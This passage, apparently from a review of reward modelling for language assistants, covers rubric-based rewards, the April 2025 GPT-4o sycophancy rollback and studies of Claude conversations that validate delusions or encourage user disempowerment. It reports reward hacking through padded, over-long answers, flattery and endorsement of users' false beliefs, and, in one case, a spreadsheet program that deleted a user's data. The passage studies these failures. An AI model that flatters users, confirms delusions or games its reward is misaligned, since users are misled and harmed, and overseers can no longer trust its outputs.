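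But appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The paper gives two reasons. First, the untrained model's cautious answers do well on appropriateness although they miss most of the specific requirements. Second, ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so extra material raises the reward. Answers from the model trained with it average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

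The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because appropriateness was 36.9 even with a single group, where there is nothing to add up. That is practically the same as with several groups, so most of the loss remained under every way of combining the criteria that the researchers tried.

Missing criteria could explain some of it. The failure clauses, which add new conditions, were worth about two points in medicine. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Verifier error may also have contributed. After training, a judge from the same family as the verifier passed answers that the evaluation judge failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

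With a weighted sum as the reward, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. The paper doesn't explain the improvement in writing.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several repairs, which helps settle the dispute. Its own repair, FORK, treats the standard rubric reward as a measure of coverage and adds a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

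To decide which sentences are necessary, an AI judge matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one point to give, which the matching sentences share equally. If five sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a fifth of a point for it. The judge also sets a threshold for each answer, and sentences with less credit count as unnecessary. A separate check covers factual correctness. With precision P and coverage C, the reward is

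(1 + β²) · P · C / (β² · P + C)

In this formula, β sets the relative importance of coverage and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 1, an answer that covers 80% of the criteria but in which only 20% of the sentences are useful scores 32%. An answer with 50% coverage and 60% useful sentences scores 55%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with each reward, and GPT-5.4 compared the results with the untrained model's answers without seeing the rubrics.

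| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length (untrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Plus criteria written during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
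| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The two general criteria in the third row required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Mahmoud and colleagues found these qualities missing, but adding the criteria barely helped. In another run, an AI judge assessed both qualities in every sentence, and the reward combined the result with coverage using the formula above. The win rate rose to 44.0%.

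A rubric can include a quality and still give it almost no influence on the reward. The rubrics in this dataset average about 26 criteria, so adding two more changes the total score only slightly. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer also doesn't reward the policy for removing one needless sentence out of ten.

Adding scores together doesn't necessarily lower precision, though. When the researchers replaced their formula with a simple average of precision and coverage, precision was 55.3%, slightly higher than with the formula, and coverage fell to 26.2%. Precision held up because it made up half of the reward. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Criteria for correctness and relevance were missing or scarce, and once added, they need enough weight that the policy can't make up for failing them with easy points elsewhere.

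The judge compared answers on much the same qualities that FORK rewards, which may have inflated FORK's results. With a different judging prompt, FORK's win rate was 84.8%, compared with 80.8% for the reward based on overall preference. The gap between the two rewards is modest in both tests, but FORK's answers cover more of the rubric. On science questions, a version of FORK with slightly more emphasis on coverage won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the standard reward.

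FORK could penalise a quality that the rubric leaves out. Suppose the rubric for a tax question lists only the deadline and the right form. A sentence warning that late payment incurs interest would help the user, but it matches no criterion, so it gets no credit and lowers precision. The standard reward would not penalise that sentence. FORK's factual check still covers claims that no criterion mentions, as long as the judge can recognise an error.

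### Adding criteria that nobody wrote in advance

A rubric can also grow during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a method called OnlineRubrics, which is the source of the "criteria written during training" in the last table. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy and an earlier version each write eight answers.
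2. A language model compares them in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the meaningful differences into new criteria with weights and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The policy trains on the original criteria and the new ones together.

One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a single criterion that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that meets this criterion gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility or the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers could produce one criterion for the irrelevant remark and another for the useful fact.

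Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Let g be the training update that the true reward would give and g′ the update from the rubric. Then

‖g − g′‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · Σ|wᵢ|

The sum runs over the weights of the missing criteria, and the square root depends only on the policy. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers the bound on the error, provided the criterion reflects something users care about and has the right weight. The bound also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes.

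With human-written rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the best version of OnlineRubrics raised this to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, that version raised the win rate only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Criteria that the language model wrote from single answers helped less, with a 48.1% win rate on AlpacaEval, so comparing two answers apparently helps the model find criteria it would otherwise miss.

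In Ryu and colleagues' medical test, OnlineRubrics raised the win rate against the untrained model from 3.1% to only 10.6%. The rubrics and questions differed from the original ones, so this doesn't directly contradict the original result. But it suggests that new criteria have limited influence when they are added to a long list whose scores are combined in a weighted sum.

Of these repairs, OnlineRubrics comes closest to rewarding a quality that nobody has named. Rezaei and colleagues found that the new criteria often concerned supporting evidence, practicality and the handling of uncertainty, and some penalised over-long lists. But the method can add a criterion for a quality only if the answers differ in it and the model comparing them detects the difference. If one answer gives the right tax deadline and the other a wrong one, the model can detect that the dates differ, but it needs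 information about the correct deadline to write a useful criterion. If both answers give the same wrong date, the comparison won't expose the error. New criteria could also come from raters' reasons for their choices, which a later section covers.

The comparing model can also produce useless criteria, so each new one needs a test. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer, "Canberra", meets the criterion for correctness but fails two needless criteria about style, so it scores lower than a wrong answer that meets both style criteria.

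The method builds a rubric before training by proposing criteria one at a time and testing each with two comparisons. In the first, a language model writes an answer that meets the criterion and then edits it so that it doesn't. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion and then edits it to comply. A criterion stays only if a judge prefers the complying version both times.

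The second comparison filters out criteria that only look useful. Suppose a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in two steps. Removing the steps from a two-step answer leaves only "29", which looks worse. But adding a second step to a good one-step answer, which points out that only 29 is not divisible by 3, doesn't improve it, so the method drops the criterion.

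Yang and colleagues also tested how well a model can judge a rubric by reading it. They had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, it was right 40% of the time from the text alone and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to fit each version. Developers who use an AI model to review rubrics should therefore have it compare answers written to fit each rubric.

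This method can propose criteria that nobody had listed, but it keeps a criterion only if the judge recognises that meeting it makes an answer better.

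## Observations of deployed assistants

Most of the training experiments used small models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of their public assistants, including a case where a new reward signal may have helped spoil a release. These accounts concern real users but give few details about the training, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

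OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

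OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o, its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company went with the good test results over a few experts' impressions, and later called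 this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same approval it had just trained the model to earn. If users tend to reward agreement, a sycophantic model does well in both training and the test.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew which changes it had made, what its tests had shown and that the released model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to produce the shift. It believed they had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably added to the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

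An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could combine like this. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point from an answer that endorses a user's mistake, while the thumbs signal adds 1.5 points. The primary signal has weight w in the total reward and the thumbs signal has weight 1 − w. At β = 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Weight of the primary signal (w) | Effect of endorsement on the reward | Odds of endorsement after training |
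|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.50 | Divided by about 150 |
| 0.7 | −0.25 | Divided by about 12 |
| 0.6 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | Multiplied by about 12 |

If three changes each lower w by 0.1 from 0.8, training still works against endorsement after any one of them but favours it after all three. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

OpenAI's account does not give the real weights or the result of a training run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan may well want to hear that it is brilliant, whereas a paid rater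 has little at stake in it.

OpenAI found better evidence of a cause when it investigated the goblins in 2026. It compared answers generated during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured the creature answers in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the tasks were the same, this is direct evidence that the reward favoured creature words or something that went with them. OpenAI also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

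The same comparison could test whether a thumbs signal favours agreement, by scoring agreeing and disagreeing answers to the same message. This would be harder because someone has to judge whether praise is deserved, whereas a program can find the word "goblin".

### Measuring sycophancy after the update

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates. In its earlier post, OpenAI had promised to change the feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

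Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no technical details. The company also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a doubtful sign of lasting benefit, because participants in the experiments on interpersonal conflicts were more inclined to return to the agreeable chatbot.

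OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

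These large drops suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new signal. The system card also doesn't explain how the score works or whether OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing. If OpenAI did use the same method, the results would partly show that the model had learned to score well on it.

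A fix for sycophancy could also shift the problem elsewhere, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for problems in ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5's problems were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve conversational tone, which matched complaints that GPT-5 was less warm, but GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. Nobody has shown that the sycophancy signal caused the cooler tone.

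By August 2026 OpenAI was testing for several related risks. Its *GPT-5.6* system card (2026) reports results for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations, but no separate sycophancy score. On the self-harm test, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in its online tests and planned to investigate the difference. Both results could be right, because the offline test is deliberately difficult and uses hostile simulated users. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, the offline and online tests agreed, but neither detected the problem.

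### Conversations that could disempower users

Sycophancy is one way an assistant can please people without helping them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider set of problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

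Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above a landscape she cares about. It might also write a public comment at her request that does not express what she thinks.

A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each type as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

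| Type | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions unchallenged | Claude confirms delusions or gives invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

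They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might raise the risk, such as treating Claude as an authority or being in a personal crisis.

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used AI models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rating. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail to meet it only on severe cases. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

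Severe potential was rare. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two types each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The researchers calculate that a rate of 0.076% would produce about 76,000 severe cases a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

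Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and Claude rarely invented things outright. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it. In cases involving value judgements and actions, users asked for verdicts on their partners or for messages to send word for word, and mostly accepted what they got.

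### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it is not only due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about failing code.

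The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement in ways that didn't fit their values. The low ratings were probably because the signs the researchers looked for in those cases often included regret. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect some harm, but mainly harm that users recognise before rating the conversation.

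These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who want reassurance may also be more likely to press thumbs-up whatever reply they get. The experiments on sycophantic advice, which assigned replies at random, are better evidence that agreement itself raises ratings.

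Disempowerment potential also became more common in the sample over the year, particularly from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the researchers list other possible causes. For example, users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or better models may have left fewer basic failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback. Rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation. The data can't show which of the other causes mattered.

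### Whether the reward model favours such answers

Users' ratings affect training only as far as they influence the reward. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, another name for a reward model trained on preferences. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim or decide what to do.
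2. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under instructions to validate users and give them orders. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that were most likely to produce disempowering answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, without those instructions, and Opus judged whether each answer supported disempowerment.
4. The researchers applied best-of-N sampling with the preference model and checked how the share of disempowering answers changed as N grew.

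Two artificial models served as comparisons. One avoided disempowering answers when it could, and the other chose them when it could. If half the answers to a prompt are disempowering, the avoiding model returns a disempowering answer only when all N answers are disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time at N = 4. A strong preference in either direction would therefore have shown up quickly as N increased.

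With the real preference model, the share did not change substantially. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a standard preference model neither strongly encourages nor strongly discourages disempowerment on these prompts. They add that training with such a model alone may not reliably reduce disempowerment, and they call for preference models that explicitly account for empowerment.

The result is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, as users apparently did, stronger selection would have produced more of them. Some part of its training, perhaps the emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, seems to have prevented that. OpenAI similarly suspected that GPT-4o's primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy, while direct user feedback had favoured it. But the thumbs ratings came from real conversations and the preference model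 test used synthetic ones, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The covariance result from the theory section implies that a flat line means scores and disempowerment were roughly uncorrelated on average. A blind spot would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the model scored disempowering answers higher on some prompts and lower on others. Shapira and colleagues found that kind of split for sycophancy, and an average over 360 prompts would hide it.

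Sharma and colleagues give examples in which the preference model scored the disempowering answer higher. In one, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks Claude to "just decide for me". An answer that orders her to eat and then work for 45 minutes scores 0.84, while one that recommends eating first but asks what sounds more doable scores −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the first answer has a 73% chance of being preferred to the second. In another example, a parent asks whether to give in to a child's tantrum over television. Both answers say no, but the one that adds "you know your kid" scores 0.56 and the other scores 1.25.

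It's debatable whether the higher-scoring answers are worse. The tired user asked for a decision about lunch, and getting one probably did her no harm. The researchers admit that their AI judge was noisy and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". If many of the answers labelled disempowering were merely direct, a good reward model should also score them neutrally. The test would be more informative if it separated bossy advice about lunch from confirmation of a delusion.

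Selecting from at most 32 answers is also fairly mild optimisation, so full training could still change the rate even though the line is flat here.

### Adding a signal for better advice

Anthropic has since trained Claude specifically on a related problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

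Anthropic used these patterns to write synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written constitution, so the reward came from stated principles instead of users' approval. To test new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and was also less sycophantic on other topics.

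Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. A version of Opus 4.7 trained without those data would have helped to show this. Claude also served as the judge in both training and testing. If Claude failed to recognise a subtle form of flattery, the training wouldn't discourage it and the test wouldn't count it.

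### Harms that users never report

Researchers found some of the harm in these studies only because users complained in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues found signs of users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit users' values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and came back with remarks like "it wasn't me". The researchers treat these figures as a probable lower bound because the count misses users who regretted a message but never told Claude. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

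Sheahan's method for ChatGPT catches some problems that users don't report directly. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for the centre of an earthquake she had just felt, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave the location of a different one. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet program, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows, so she lost her data.

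According to Sheahan, users seemed unable to notice some of the problems. But the search starts with conversations in which the user's mood worsens, so it is least likely to find bad advice that leaves people happy. Someone may thank ChatGPT and leave after getting the wrong tax deadline in a friendly, confident answer, or after hearing that her partner is entirely to blame.

Transcripts don't record what happens after a conversation. Anthropic notes that they can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals, but it didn't find out what difference Claude's advice made. Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterwards to learn what they did with the advice.

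## Trials of richer feedback: reasons, targeted questions and delayed ratings

Interviewing users weeks after a conversation would change when they give feedback. Researchers have also changed what they ask, either by having raters explain why they prefer an answer or by choosing comparisons that resolve a specific uncertainty. Raters' reasons can help when several reward functions fit the same choices. Targeted questions are useful for qualities that raters neglected or that the first comparisons didn't test. Delayed ratings are useful for qualities that become apparent only after someone has acted on the advice.

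### Checking a judge against people's reasons

Some reward models write a short critique of two answers before picking one. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the same answer as the human rater and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a model can earn this reward with a bad critique, because even a guess is right half the time. In one of their examples, a model and a human rater both pick the first of two answers about the French Revolution. The model calls both answers factually correct and picks the first for its structure, but the rater picked it because the second contained historical errors.

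The researchers measured how often this happens with HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes raters' written critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. Some of these critiques may have made good points that the rater had missed. But on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand, comparing them with the human critiques gave the right verdict 92% of the time. When Gemini judged the critiques without seeing the human ones, it was right 73% of the time.

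Their method rewards the model for giving the rater's reasons. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and computes

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's points that the rater also made, and R is the share of the rater's points that the model made. A wrong pick earns 0, a right pick earns 1, and a right pick with F1 above 0.5 earns a bonus. Suppose the rater makes two points and the model makes three. If the model's three include both of the rater's, F1 is 0.8 and the model gets the bonus. If they include only one, F1 is 0.4 and it doesn't.

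Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without a critique, and kept updating it as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with a critique did worse than ignoring the critiques.

A judge with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks when trained with the critiques and 61.6% when trained on choices alone. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The difference was larger when the researchers used the judges to train a chat model and to choose between programs. Four AI models preferred the answers of the chat model trained with the critique-trained judge in 52% of comparisons, and those of the chat model trained with the other judge in 39%. The first model's answers were also shorter. On a coding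 test, choosing the program that the critique-trained judge rated best out of eight raised accuracy from 77% to 86%, while using the other judge lowered it to 75%.

A rater's critique contains only what she noticed. If she prefers the answer with the wrong tax deadline because its layout is clearer, a judge that picks the other answer gets 0, however good its critique. If she prefers the right answer, again for its layout, a judge that mentions the other answer's wrong date makes a point she didn't, which lowers P and can make the judge miss the bonus.

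### Guesses that people can correct

People can also give reasons by correcting a list of guesses. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, build the list in four steps:

1. A language model looks at pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "conciseness" for chatbot answers.
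3. It judges which of two options has more of each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these verdicts into scores.
4. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best predicts the scores.

After someone chooses between two films, the system shows her the three dimensions on which the films differ most, with a guess about her taste in each. In one version of the method she keeps or removes each guess. In another she can change it on a five-level scale that runs from "skip" to "love". The fit then looks for the weights θ that minimise

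−Σ log σ(u · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here u is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions. The first term fits the weights to the choices, and the second keeps them small. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights that her corrections imply.

In two preregistered studies, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 choices about films. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when predicting choices left out of the fit.

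| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing guesses, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing the level, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline. For films, though not for dilemmas, predictions based on the directions in which the embeddings vary most were about as good as those based on named dimensions. The corrections helped in three of the four cases, and helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. The drop of 0.7 points in the fourth case could be due to chance.

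Participants also compared summaries of their tastes from the corrected and uncorrected models. They preferred the corrected model's summary in all four cases, including the one where that model predicted their choices no better. So people's approval of an explanation, like their approval of an answer, is poor evidence that it is right.

Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't run a human test of the corrections on chatbot answers. Their 15 dimensions for such answers covered only 6% of the variation between embeddings, compared with 15–17% in the other three domains. The fit ignores everything outside the named dimensions, so any quality the language model did not name becomes a blind spot.

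The method could still help with accuracy, because raters can say they care about a quality even when they can't recognise it. A rater who can't tell which tax deadline is right can confirm that she wants the right one. The developer then knows to give accuracy a large weight, but still needs another way to find out which answer is accurate.

What people leave out of their reasons can also be informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which example they prefer and which features matter. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method can infer that she doesn't care about its weight. That is sensible for mushrooms, because their features are easy to see. But if someone rating tax advice never mentions accuracy, the same inference would treat her as indifferent to it, when she may have been unable to check it.

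### Preferences that a dataset can measure

Developers can try to infer raters' reasons from their choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder represents the difference as 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair, and a language model describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

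Across seven datasets, these few features achieved an average of 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the features revealed preferences that a developer might not want to train on. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points and Markdown formatting raised it by 19. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered the win rate by 14 points.

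In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices. An AI judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Movva and colleagues expected an imperfect match because explanations are often brief and people describe their own reasoning poorly. A rater may not realise how strongly formatting sways her, for example, so stated reasons and discovered features can complement each other.

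The features also show which preferences a dataset could measure. Two projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. One sampled answers from 21 models, and its pairs differed mostly in tone and in whether the answer engaged with the question. The other asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and its pairs differed more in content. Raters' choices can't reveal a preference about a quality that never differs between the two answers in a pair. Developers can check for this before paying raters, because finding the features doesn't require labels.

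A developer who finds an unwanted preference can correct the labels. Movva and colleagues did this for Arena examples in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals, and safety on *RewardBench 2* improved by 37% with no loss of overall performance. The method is less suited to factual errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and two answers that differ only in a date probably have nearly the same embedding.

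### Aiming questions at a gap

A developer who knows what the data didn't determine can choose the next comparison to help determine it. In the invented example from the section on comparison data, the choices determined only the sum of the weights on accuracy and tidiness, which was 2.20. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one with a weight of 1.10 on each quality and one with all 2.20 on tidiness. The table shows the chance that a rater picks the first answer under each function, and how much her choice is expected to reveal about which function is right.

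| Comparison | Equal weights | Tidiness only | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and tidy, or neither | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Accurate and tidy, or only tidy | 75% | 50% | 0.05 bits |
| Only accurate, or only tidy | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |

The last comparison reveals about three times as much as the second.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this idea to robots. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from people. Their method has four steps:

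1. The robot sorts features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It finds neglected features from how they vary across the person's demonstrations, and a language model reads the task description to filter out irrelevant ones.
2. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
3. It shows the person the two movements whose comparison should reveal the most, which will usually differ in a neglected feature.
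4. It tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks her to focus on that.

The fourth step changes how the robot interprets her choice. The chance that she prefers movement A is

σ(Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)))

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and βᵢ is how much attention she gives it. After the instruction, the robot sets βᵢ to zero for every feature it didn't name.

The researchers simulated two scenes with eight features each and designated one or two features as neglected. They tested the method, without the spoken instruction, against standard question selection, which starts from the flawed estimates. With the method, the robot's top-ranked movements were on average 13.0% better by the true reward after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions, when the robot had to learn about both its distance from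 a person and the direction a utensil pointed.

Telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first. But when only one feature was neglected, performance peaked early and then declined. The answers showed the simulated person's preferences about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot to carry coffee, answering ten questions for each task. Both the corrected starting point and the instruction improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer. But participants didn't clearly prefer having it, and one wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest. The study didn't test whether a robot can identify neglected features by itself, because the researchers gave it the correct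 list. They also told participants what the robot was supposed to achieve.

### What carries over to language models

Choosing comparisons by expected information carries over most easily, because it requires only a set of plausible reward functions and their predictions. A developer could create an informative pair by editing answers, for example by tidying a wrong answer and leaving the correct one untidy. REFORM also creates new training pairs, but it assumes the correct label, whereas in this method a person supplies the label.

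Finding the gap is harder because a table of choices contains no demonstrations, and if accuracy never affected the choices, the raters may have been indifferent to it or unable to judge it. The language model that filters irrelevant features could help by inferring from the question alone that accuracy matters in tax advice. A fitted weight near zero for accuracy would then prompt further questions.

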